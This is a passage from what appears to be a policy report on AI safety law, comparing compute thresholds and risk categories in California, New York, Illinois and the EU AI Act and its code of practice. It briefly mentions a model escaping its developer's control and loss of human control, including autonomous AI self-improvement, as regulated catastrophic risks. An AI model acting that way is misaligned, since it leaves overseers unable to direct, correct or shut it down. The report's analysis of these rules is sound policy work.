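| Outside check | yearly independent audit from 2026 | developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Changing the compute figure | a state agency, by regulation | the legislature, after yearly recommendations |

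Newsom's position was more consistent than it looks, because an inaccurate threshold does less damage when it triggers a duty to publish documents than when it allows the law to forbid a release. But this reasoning supports weaker consequences, and it doesn't address the risk from small, dangerous models that he was worried about.

A late amendment to California's SB 53 also changed how the bill classified capabilities, folding the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The final text describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious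 crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The dangers that experts worry about are still recognisable, but the law has no separate category for what a model can do, regardless of how likely or severe the harm would be.

Another amendment excluded information that is publicly available in substantially the same form. This is a version of the no-AI baseline in the companies' thresholds and will be just as hard to apply. The amendments also limited certain critical safety incidents to cases of actual harm. The theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) does not count as a critical safety incident under that heading unless someone has died or been injured.

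Capability thresholds survive in SB 53, but the companies write them. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can therefore punish broken promises, which was not possible under the Seoul commitments, but it cannot decide that "meaningful" help with a weapon begins at a lower level than the company thinks. A company whose framework ignored cyberattacks might still have to explain the omission, because the statute names them.

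### What New York gave up, and Illinois put back

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar negotiation, mostly after the legislature had voted for it in June 2025. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the original law applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computation cost more than $100 million. It also applied to smaller models trained on the outputs of those models, a technique called knowledge distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation gives the smaller model some of the larger one's abilities at much lower cost.

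Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026).

California's wording replaced much of the RAISE Act's text, though several New York provisions stayed (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

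New York's amended RAISE Act defines large developers by revenue instead of spending on compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also removed the distillation clause and the original ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

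Suppose a company spends $6 million distilling a frontier model. At the prices used above, that buys about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4% of the threshold. The original law's distillation clause would have covered the new model. The amended law doesn't, because the model falls below the threshold and the definition no longer considers where its abilities came from.

New York kept some rules stricter than California's. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write regulations and recommend changes to the act.

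Illinois then required independent audits, which California had dropped. Its law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in any state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditors check whether a company has met the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework, but they have no authority to replace a threshold they consider too high.

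### Where compute and capability come apart

DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly better training methods can make a compute limit less useful. It came out five months after Meta's 405-billion-parameter model and used less than a tenth of the training compute, but DeepSeek reported that its base model did better on most of the benchmarks it compared. A developer's own comparison calls for some caution, but even if the two were only roughly equal, a model well below the EU's compute threshold would have matched one above it.

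Distillation can widen the gap. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, generated largely with its reasoning model, R1. One of them, built on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, by DeepSeek's account, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Alibaba had trained its model family on up to 18 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the original training run. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, one pass through them would have added 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original run. Both amounts count under the state laws, but their total is still under 4% of the threshold.

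Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses at run time, which grows when it reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that developers can often cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute at run time. On that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but only the second would be a frontier model under California law. In the simulated network attacks described earlier, models likewise got further when they could process more text.

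Even within one company, the more capable model may not be the one trained with more compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning after the main training run, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains. The comparison is an estimate because OpenAI has published neither figure.

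### How fast does a fixed limit drift?

If a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ operations today and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, it will require 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations after t years. The requirement falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, while the legal limit stays the same.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
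| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 8.0 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²² | 1.4 years |

The 10²⁶ figure is now three years old. Under the middle assumption, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ today, fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model in the first example required.

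The rates in the table roughly span the published estimates. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that the gain was about four times a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large models more than small ones. If so, small models have become dangerous more slowly than the table implies. These estimates also mostly measure how well models predict text, and nobody has established that their ability to help with weapons improves at the same rate.

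A fixed limit also goes out of date by covering more and more models, because companies keep spending more on training and chips keep getting cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. The threshold would then cover dozens of fairly ordinary models, though no known model had reached it in 2023.

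So the compute threshold is becoming too high to catch a fixed danger and too low to single out frontier models, and a legislature can't correct both errors by moving it. California's yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of a frontier model on "foundation models at the frontier", which would probably mean raising the threshold. If 10²⁶ operations were once enough to produce a dangerous ability, a higher threshold would exempt models that have it, though they would be no safer than before.

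### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limitations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is correlated with risk, measurable before deployment and difficult to evade cheaply. They propose using it to identify models that deserve further scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Koessler and colleagues agree, as did most of the surveyed experts outside industry. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers existing thresholds short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

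The defenders are right that a filter may let through some harmless models, since the only result is an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because that model never gets the better test. A filter therefore needs a low threshold, or another way to select models that fall below it.

Negotiators have tended to remove provisions that would cover models below the compute threshold. SB 1047's benchmark clause and New York's distillation clause both did this, and neither is in the final texts. The remaining conditions mostly narrow coverage. South Korea's additional criteria can exempt a model above 10²⁶ but can't bring in one below it, and the American revenue test exempts some companies from the heavier duties. The case for using compute as a first filter also depends on someone applying a better test afterwards, which California leaves to the developer.

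### The precedent of computer exports

The United States has used a computing limit before, to control exports of fast computers. The limit was on a machine's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas the AI laws count the total operations in a training run. Fast computers can help a government design nuclear weapons or break codes. As with AI, regulators used a computing limit because it is easier to calculate a computer's speed than to find out what a foreign buyer will do with it.

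Experts also had a method for setting the limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) proposed two bounds. The lower bound was the speed of machines that had become too widely available to control. The upper bound was based on the minimum speed each military application needed. A limit made sense only between the two. If widely available machines became fast enough for the applications that mattered, controlling exports by speed would no longer protect those applications.

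For a middle group of countries that included China, Russia and India, presidents raised the limits as follows:

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

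The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, more than doubling every year on average. Ordinary computers had become fast enough to exceed the old limits. In 1999 the controls covered Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, which Apple showed surrounded by tanks in an advertisement.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the 1995 decision in 1998. It criticized the justification for the decision but did not object to every increase. GAO found that the government had relied on the Stanford study by Goodman and his co-authors, which lacked empirical evidence for its conclusion that machines below a certain speed were uncontrollable. The study also did not assess how countries of concern could use faster computers for military purposes. By the time of the review,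 Congress had passed a law requiring the president to justify further increases and assess their effect on national security.

GAO objected again in 2002. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* concluded that the president's report did not adequately justify raising the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The president's report relied heavily on the expected availability of faster machines and did not address the possibility that unrestricted exports would give countries of concern computers they had found difficult to build themselves. In terms of the 1995 method, the government kept updating the lower bound but neglected the upper one. California's review could easily repeat this mistake, because it is simpler to find out which models are at the frontier than how much compute a dangerous model needs.

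The unit, MTOPS, eventually failed as well, because it measured newer processors poorly and buyers could link many uncontrolled machines into a cluster that was faster than any single controlled machine. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts floating-point calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second.

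That measure suited scientific supercomputers, but AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. When the department restricted AI chips in October 2022, it needed a new formula, which combined a chip's speed on shorter numbers with how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing speed but a slower connection to other chips. A year later, the department dropped connection speed from the test and added a measure of performance relative to chip area.

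## What did negotiation change in the risk categories of the EU AI Act?

The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to only one of the act's categories. The act otherwise classifies AI by what people use it for. The same software may be unregulated when it sorts email, strictly regulated when it ranks job applicants, and illegal when an employer uses it to read workers' emotions.

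Three institutions negotiated these categories. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament each drew up their own version, then settled the differences in trilogues, which are closed three-way talks with the Commission. The act entered into force in August 2024. By spring 2026 the same institutions were in trilogues again to amend it.

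### The Commission's four levels

People usually describe the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) as a pyramid with four levels of risk:

| Level | Examples in 2021 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | social scoring by public authorities | ban |
| High | recruitment, credit scoring, border control, safety parts of products | risk management, documentation, human oversight, a check before sale |
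| Limited | chatbots, deepfakes | people must be told |
| Minimal | spam filters, video games | none |

A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needed an outside safety check under EU product law. Or its purpose could appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts.

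The proposal claims to set "a solid risk methodology" for this list. Before adding a use to Annex III, the Commission would have to consider eight factors, including how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it could be reversed. Commission staff also compiled evidence of possible harms for the uses they chose. But the proposal gave the factors no weights and set no threshold for inclusion. Two careful assessors could apply all eight to software that grades exams and still disagree about whether it belonged on the list. IARC's written rules for classifying carcinogens leave less room for such disagreement.

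The risk categories are hard to base on measurement, partly because of the harms they cover. Annex III mostly concerns fundamental rights, and harms such as unfair hiring have no equivalent of a dose-response curve. Earlier schemes also used different categories. Germany's Data Ethics Commission called for five levels in 2019, and the first test in a 2020 European Commission white paper was whether a whole sector, such as health care or transport, was high-risk.

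Independent experts did not draw up the list either. The 52-person expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018 wrote ethical guidelines but did not rank uses by danger. Even the guidelines involved bargaining. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who worked on the group's "red lines" (uses that Europe should never allow), complained in 2019 that the phrase had disappeared under pressure from other members, many of whom came from industry. In December 2020 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first version of the Act's assessment a negative opinion. It let a revised version proceed the following March, on condition that the Commission took its recommendations into account.

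Annex III was therefore the Commission's judgement, informed by evidence, so the negotiators had no expert classification to overrule. The four tests of survival are still useful for comparing the final categories with the Commission's, but the Commission's list was not a measurement of risk.

The high-risk category was also hard to apply. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German study, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft rules. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the market. Companies that complained about the category therefore had reason to object to its lack of clarity as well as its cost.

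### Who decides whether a listed system is high-risk?

The Council started to revise Annex III within months. Council of the EU (2021), its first partial compromise, drew on written comments from 18 member states. The Council's full position of December 2022 deleted three uses (deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and travel document checks) and added two (critical digital infrastructure, and life and health insurance). Parliament wanted to add systems that influence voters and the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms. The final list includes the voter systems but not the recommendation systems.

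New evidence of danger seems to have prompted few of these trades. All three of the Council's deletions favoured police and border services, which governments run.

The more important change was Article 6(3), often called the filter. In the Commission's proposal, every system with a listed purpose was high-risk. The Council wanted to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted a listed system to count as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A company that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which would then have had three months to object.

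Negotiators combined the two ideas. Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the draft agreement, shows the text shortly before its formal adoption. In the final act, a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format.
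- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It finds departures from earlier decision patterns, for example in a teacher's grading, without replacing the human assessment.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as performance at work, so software that ranks applicants doesn't qualify for the exemption.

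There is a good technical argument for the filter. Annex III classifies systems by purpose and lists the purposes where harm is possible, so without an exception a CV formatter would be subject to the same requirements as a program that rejects candidates. The filter exempts listed systems that are unlikely to cause harm.

The main objection to the filter is that the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, decides for itself whether the filter applies. According to press reports in October 2023, Parliament's own legal service warned that this gave companies too much discretion and created legal uncertainty. It also warned of a conflict with the principle of equal treatment, since similar systems could face different duties. More than a hundred civil-society organisations had already asked the negotiators to remove the filter.

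The negotiators kept the exemption that lets a provider decide that its listed system is not high-risk, but dropped Parliament's three-month check of that decision. The provider must document its assessment and register the system in a public database, but it does not need approval. If an authority later notices that the system was misclassified, it can reclassify it and fine the provider if the misclassification was meant to avoid the rules.

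The exemption for preparatory tasks could cause the most trouble. A program that summarises asylum claims prepares for a decision, but a busy official may read only the summary. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines by February 2026 but in May had only a draft, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which includes a section on the role of human involvement.

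Negotiation kept the eight high-risk areas but made the boundary within each less certain. Classification had depended only on whether a system's purpose was listed, but it now also depends on the provider's view of the risk. The act also lets the Commission weigh a system's benefits when it revises the list.

The 2024 text kept the main duties that follow from a high-risk classification. The European Commission can add, change or remove uses within the eight areas, but adding an area requires a new law. In 2026 the Commission reported on whether the listed uses and the prohibited practices needed amendment. It does not have to review the areas until August 2028.

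### Face recognition and emotion recognition

The Commission had proposed a short list of prohibited practices, and the hardest bargaining was over police use of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. It is "real-time" if the system identifies people as they walk past the camera.

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final act, 2024 |
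|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification by police in public places | banned, with three exceptions | banned | banned, with three exceptions |
| Identification by police from recorded footage | high-risk | banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's permission | high-risk, with authorisation |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | duty to inform people | banned | banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
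| Emotion recognition by police and border guards | high-risk | banned | high-risk |

Parliament had expert support for its position. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places, and for a ban on emotion recognition except in narrow cases such as health care.

Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that the Council largely prevailed on these points in the December 2023 trilogue. Police may use real-time identification to look for certain victims and missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. Parliament obtained tighter conditions than the Commission had proposed, though. The Commission's text covered suspects in 32 types of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, whereas the final act covers 16 types and requires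 a maximum sentence of at least four.

Evidence about the technology cannot explain the exceptions. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, five of whom are wanted, and the system finds four of them. If it also wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only 4 of about 104 alerts are correct. That proportion would be the same whether the police were looking for terrorists or shoplifters. Governments value those arrests differently, which is a political judgment that elected negotiators are entitled to make.

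The act follows the evidence on emotion recognition only in part. It bans the technology in workplaces and schools but allows it at the border, where it is classified as high-risk. The preamble cites serious concerns about the technology's scientific basis, because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person may show them differently over a lifetime. It also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and between schools and pupils. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a traveller whom a border guard suspects of lying.

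The scope of the face recognition ban ended up close to the Commission's proposal. The treatment of emotion recognition moved towards the data protection authorities' advice, but the ban does not cover the police. The criterion for banning a practice always mixed evidence and values. Breaking these bans carries the act's most severe penalty, a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Experts have no direct way to revise them, because the Commission's delegated powers to update parts of the act without a new law do not cover the bans.

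### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no category for general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Parliament's June 2023 version placed duties on every developer of a foundation model. In October 2023, negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with extra duties only for the most capable models.

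In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish a description of each model and face no sanctions at first. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so duties on models would contradict the act's approach.

That was a fair reading of the 2021 proposal, but a less convincing way to handle the dangers that experts associate with advanced models. A list of intended uses will miss the danger that a chatbot could help someone build biological weapons, because nobody markets a chatbot for that purpose. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. The governments also had commercial reasons to object, because France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha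 were trying to compete with much larger American developers.

The December trilogue lasted more than 37 hours, and the negotiators settled the question in the first 22. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The agreement included the codes that the three countries had wanted, but as a way for developers to comply with binding rules.

The act defines a category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which a model can enter in two ways. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the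 provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The second way is for the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, even if it used less compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
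- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria measure how widely people use a model rather than what it can do. They make sense in a risk classification because a flaw in a popular model can harm more people. They are less useful for identifying a model that could help a single attacker.

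The designation route lets the EU cover capable models below its compute threshold, an option California and New York gave up. For example, the Commission could designate a small model distilled from a dangerous larger one. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and the expert panel can only alert it, not designate the model itself.

### Why 10²⁵?

The Commission explained the threshold in a question-and-answer document published after the deal. It said that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that researchers did not yet understand the capabilities of models above it well enough.

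This explains why the EU's threshold is lower than the American one, which GPT-4 did not reach. But the Commission's reason is only about which models the threshold covers. It doesn't establish that a dangerous ability appears at 10²⁵, and a threshold of 1.5 × 10²⁵ would also have covered GPT-4.

The figure also left out the models that Mistral had published by then, which were much smaller. That probably made the compromise easier for France to accept, but it does not show that anyone chose the figure for this purpose.

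The 10²⁵ presumption works much as most respondents to the OECD survey wanted, because providers above the threshold must evaluate their models and reduce the risks they find. A separate code of practice covers which risks they must consider. Agence Europe's account of the deal also lists adversarial testing, cybersecurity measures and reports of serious incidents. The criterion partly survives, since the legal category depends on capability and compute is only evidence of it.

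The category is nevertheless defined relative to the most advanced models rather than by a fixed level of danger. A model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon may therefore no longer meet the definition once the leading models are far more capable.

The best feature of this part of the act is that the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Under the amended rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, so one reluctant government can't block an update. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold.

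The act is less clear about whether an update should raise or lower the threshold. The Commission must consider both improvements in algorithms, which would justify lowering it, and more efficient hardware, which creates pressure to raise it. Negotiators meant to single out GPT-4 and one or two rivals, but Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

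### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had taken effect, the Commission proposed to amend the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of simplifications. Its most urgent item was a delay to the duties for the uses in Annex III, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The technical standards meant to help companies comply were late.

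Parliament also proposed moving every law in Section A of the act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws, to Section B. The act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A. For products covered by Section B, most of those duties take effect only once the EU writes them into the separate law for each product.

The Council refused, and its officials warned in a note of 17 April, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), that medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery would be "largely exempted" from the high-risk rules in the foreseeable future. They offered to reduce duplication in other ways. The Council and Parliament met on 28 April but failed to agree. In a second note two days later, the Council complained that Parliament had seemed "on the verge of accepting" a "very generous" package before turning it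 down.

That note listed further concessions the governments might make. Option C allowed the Commission to switch off a wider range of AI Act duties where product law already offered equivalent protection. Option D moved only machinery to Section B. Parliament got the main elements of both in the agreement the institutions reached on 7 May. The Commission will also switch off the duties through delegated acts, to which Parliament can object, rather than through the implementing acts the Council had offered.

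The published reasons for the changes are of quite different kinds:

| Change | Official reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties move from August 2026 to December 2027 | standards and national authorities are late | timing |
| Duties for AI in products move from August 2027 to August 2028 | the same | timing |
| Machinery moves to its own law | two laws overlap | competence and cost |
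| Product law can replace some AI Act duties | duplication | competence and cost |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" | some systems in the category pose no danger to health or safety | partly technical |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | severe and spreading harm | evidence of harm |

Moving the machinery law to another section of the Act did not make factory robots safer. Whether workers lose protection depends on the Commission, which must add matching requirements to that law and have them apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so faithfully and on time, the legal boundary will have moved but the duties will stay much the same.

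The new definition of a safety component is harder to judge. AI that merely improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. A program that shortens the wait for a lift would probably not count, while one that controls the lift's brakes would. The distinction is sensible, but the Council's April notes give a blunter aim than the official preamble does: "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk".

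The definition also became narrower in the last days of the talks. The draft of 30 April did not count an outside check towards high-risk status if the check was required only because of risks other than health, safety or cybersecurity, such as radio interference. The published law drops cybersecurity from that list, so a connected device that needs an outside check only because hackers might attack it now seems to fall outside the high-risk category. The preamble gives no technical reason for the change.

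The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers that use the Article 6(3) filter to register their systems, but Parliament and the Council kept this safeguard. These providers no longer have to publish a summary of their grounds for considering a system safe. They must keep their assessment and show it to an authority on request, but journalists and rejected job applicants can't check the reasoning.

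### When a delay becomes an exemption

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Companies therefore know when the duties will start, but the standards might not be ready by then.

The 16-month delay also changes which systems the high-risk requirements cover. Systems launched before the requirements take effect, including those launched during the delay, have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the law's preamble, this applies to a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply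 by August 2030.

Software changes often, so many of these systems will eventually lose the exemption. But the rule still gives companies a reason to avoid significant changes, possibly including ones that would make the systems safer.

Negotiation also added a ban that was not in the Commission's Omnibus proposal. Parliament and the Council both wanted to prohibit AI that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties.

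The prohibition covers products designed to produce such images. A provider also breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification and it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. This second test resembles the capability thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. Legislators adopted it within about eight months of the original proposal, without a compute figure, for a harm that people could already see.

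The Omnibus amends dozens of provisions, but not the article that classifies models with systemic risk, so the training compute threshold remains 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

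## Who decided which systemic risks the EU's code of practice must cover?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the list of those risks largely to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. They named four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each company judges for itself whether its model poses any other systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination, which was on the experts' first list.

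### A voluntary code for binding duties

Providers of models with systemic risk can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the duties behind it either way. They may rely on the code to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must show compliance another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

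The official text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the act. A harmonised standard, the EU's usual technical rulebook, would give companies a legal presumption that they comply. The code is meant to fill the gap until such a standard exists.

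### Who wrote it, and who could refuse it

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. Nine of them were responsible for the chapter on safety and security, including Markus Anderljung, who had written the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett.

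These rules are closer to IARC's than to the way companies write their own frameworks. But IARC forbids outsiders from lobbying its working groups, whereas the code's drafters held workshops with the companies they were writing rules for. They also met representatives of the member states and Parliament. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336.

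The AI Office and the AI Board, where member states sit, assessed whether the finished code was adequate, but nobody outside the group of drafters voted on individual risks. The Office and the Board accepted the code on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties on general-purpose models took effect. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules instead.

The AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the code. In a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign, so the list might fit better in the office's own guidelines. The drafters' list stayed in the code, so a company that refuses to sign has made no commitment to assess the four named risks, although the act's general duty still applies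 to it.

### Four versions of the list

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | listed | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
| Cyber offence | listed | mandatory | mandatory | mandatory |
| Loss of control | listed | mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | mandatory | mandatory |
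| Manipulation | listed, with persuasion | mandatory if large-scale and harmful | mandatory | mandatory |
| Automated AI research | listed separately | an example under loss of oversight | no separate entry | a possible source of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | listed | mandatory if illegal | optional | provider must consider it, then decides |
| Child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images | not among the six listed types | provider must consider them | optional | provider must consider them, then decides |

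Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the six types of systemic risk in the first draft. That draft already required signatories to base their risk assessments on the list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy that draws mainly on the third draft, names the same four risks as the final text.

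The entries also changed in ways their labels don't show. The second draft's CBRN entry covered attacks, and its example was making weapons easier for malicious actors to obtain. The final entry also covers accidents, as well as models that increase the damage a weapon could do. The manipulation entry became narrower. The first draft's examples included election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code*. The final entry requires the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, so it would not cover a model that only makes people's writing more alike.

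### Why automated AI research lost its own entry

The first draft treated automated AI research as a risk because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable results. The second draft moved it under loss of human oversight and also added it to a separate list of capabilities that can give rise to risks. The drafters explained that model capabilities "are not risks in themselves" but matter when a provider analyses a risk. They did not mention automated research by name, but their explanation is consistent with how they reclassified it.

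The distinction is sound, much like the one between hazard and risk, but it left a gap. Suppose a model lets a company do five years of AI research in one, with people in charge throughout. Under the first draft, the acceleration itself would have been a reason for concern. The final entry covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one possible cause. A provider could argue that research under close human direction doesn't qualify, however fast it goes.

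### The dispute over discrimination

The second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list but confined it to large-scale illegal discrimination and excluded intentional misuse. Its example was a model whose bias passes into many products that other companies build on it. The third draft moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration".

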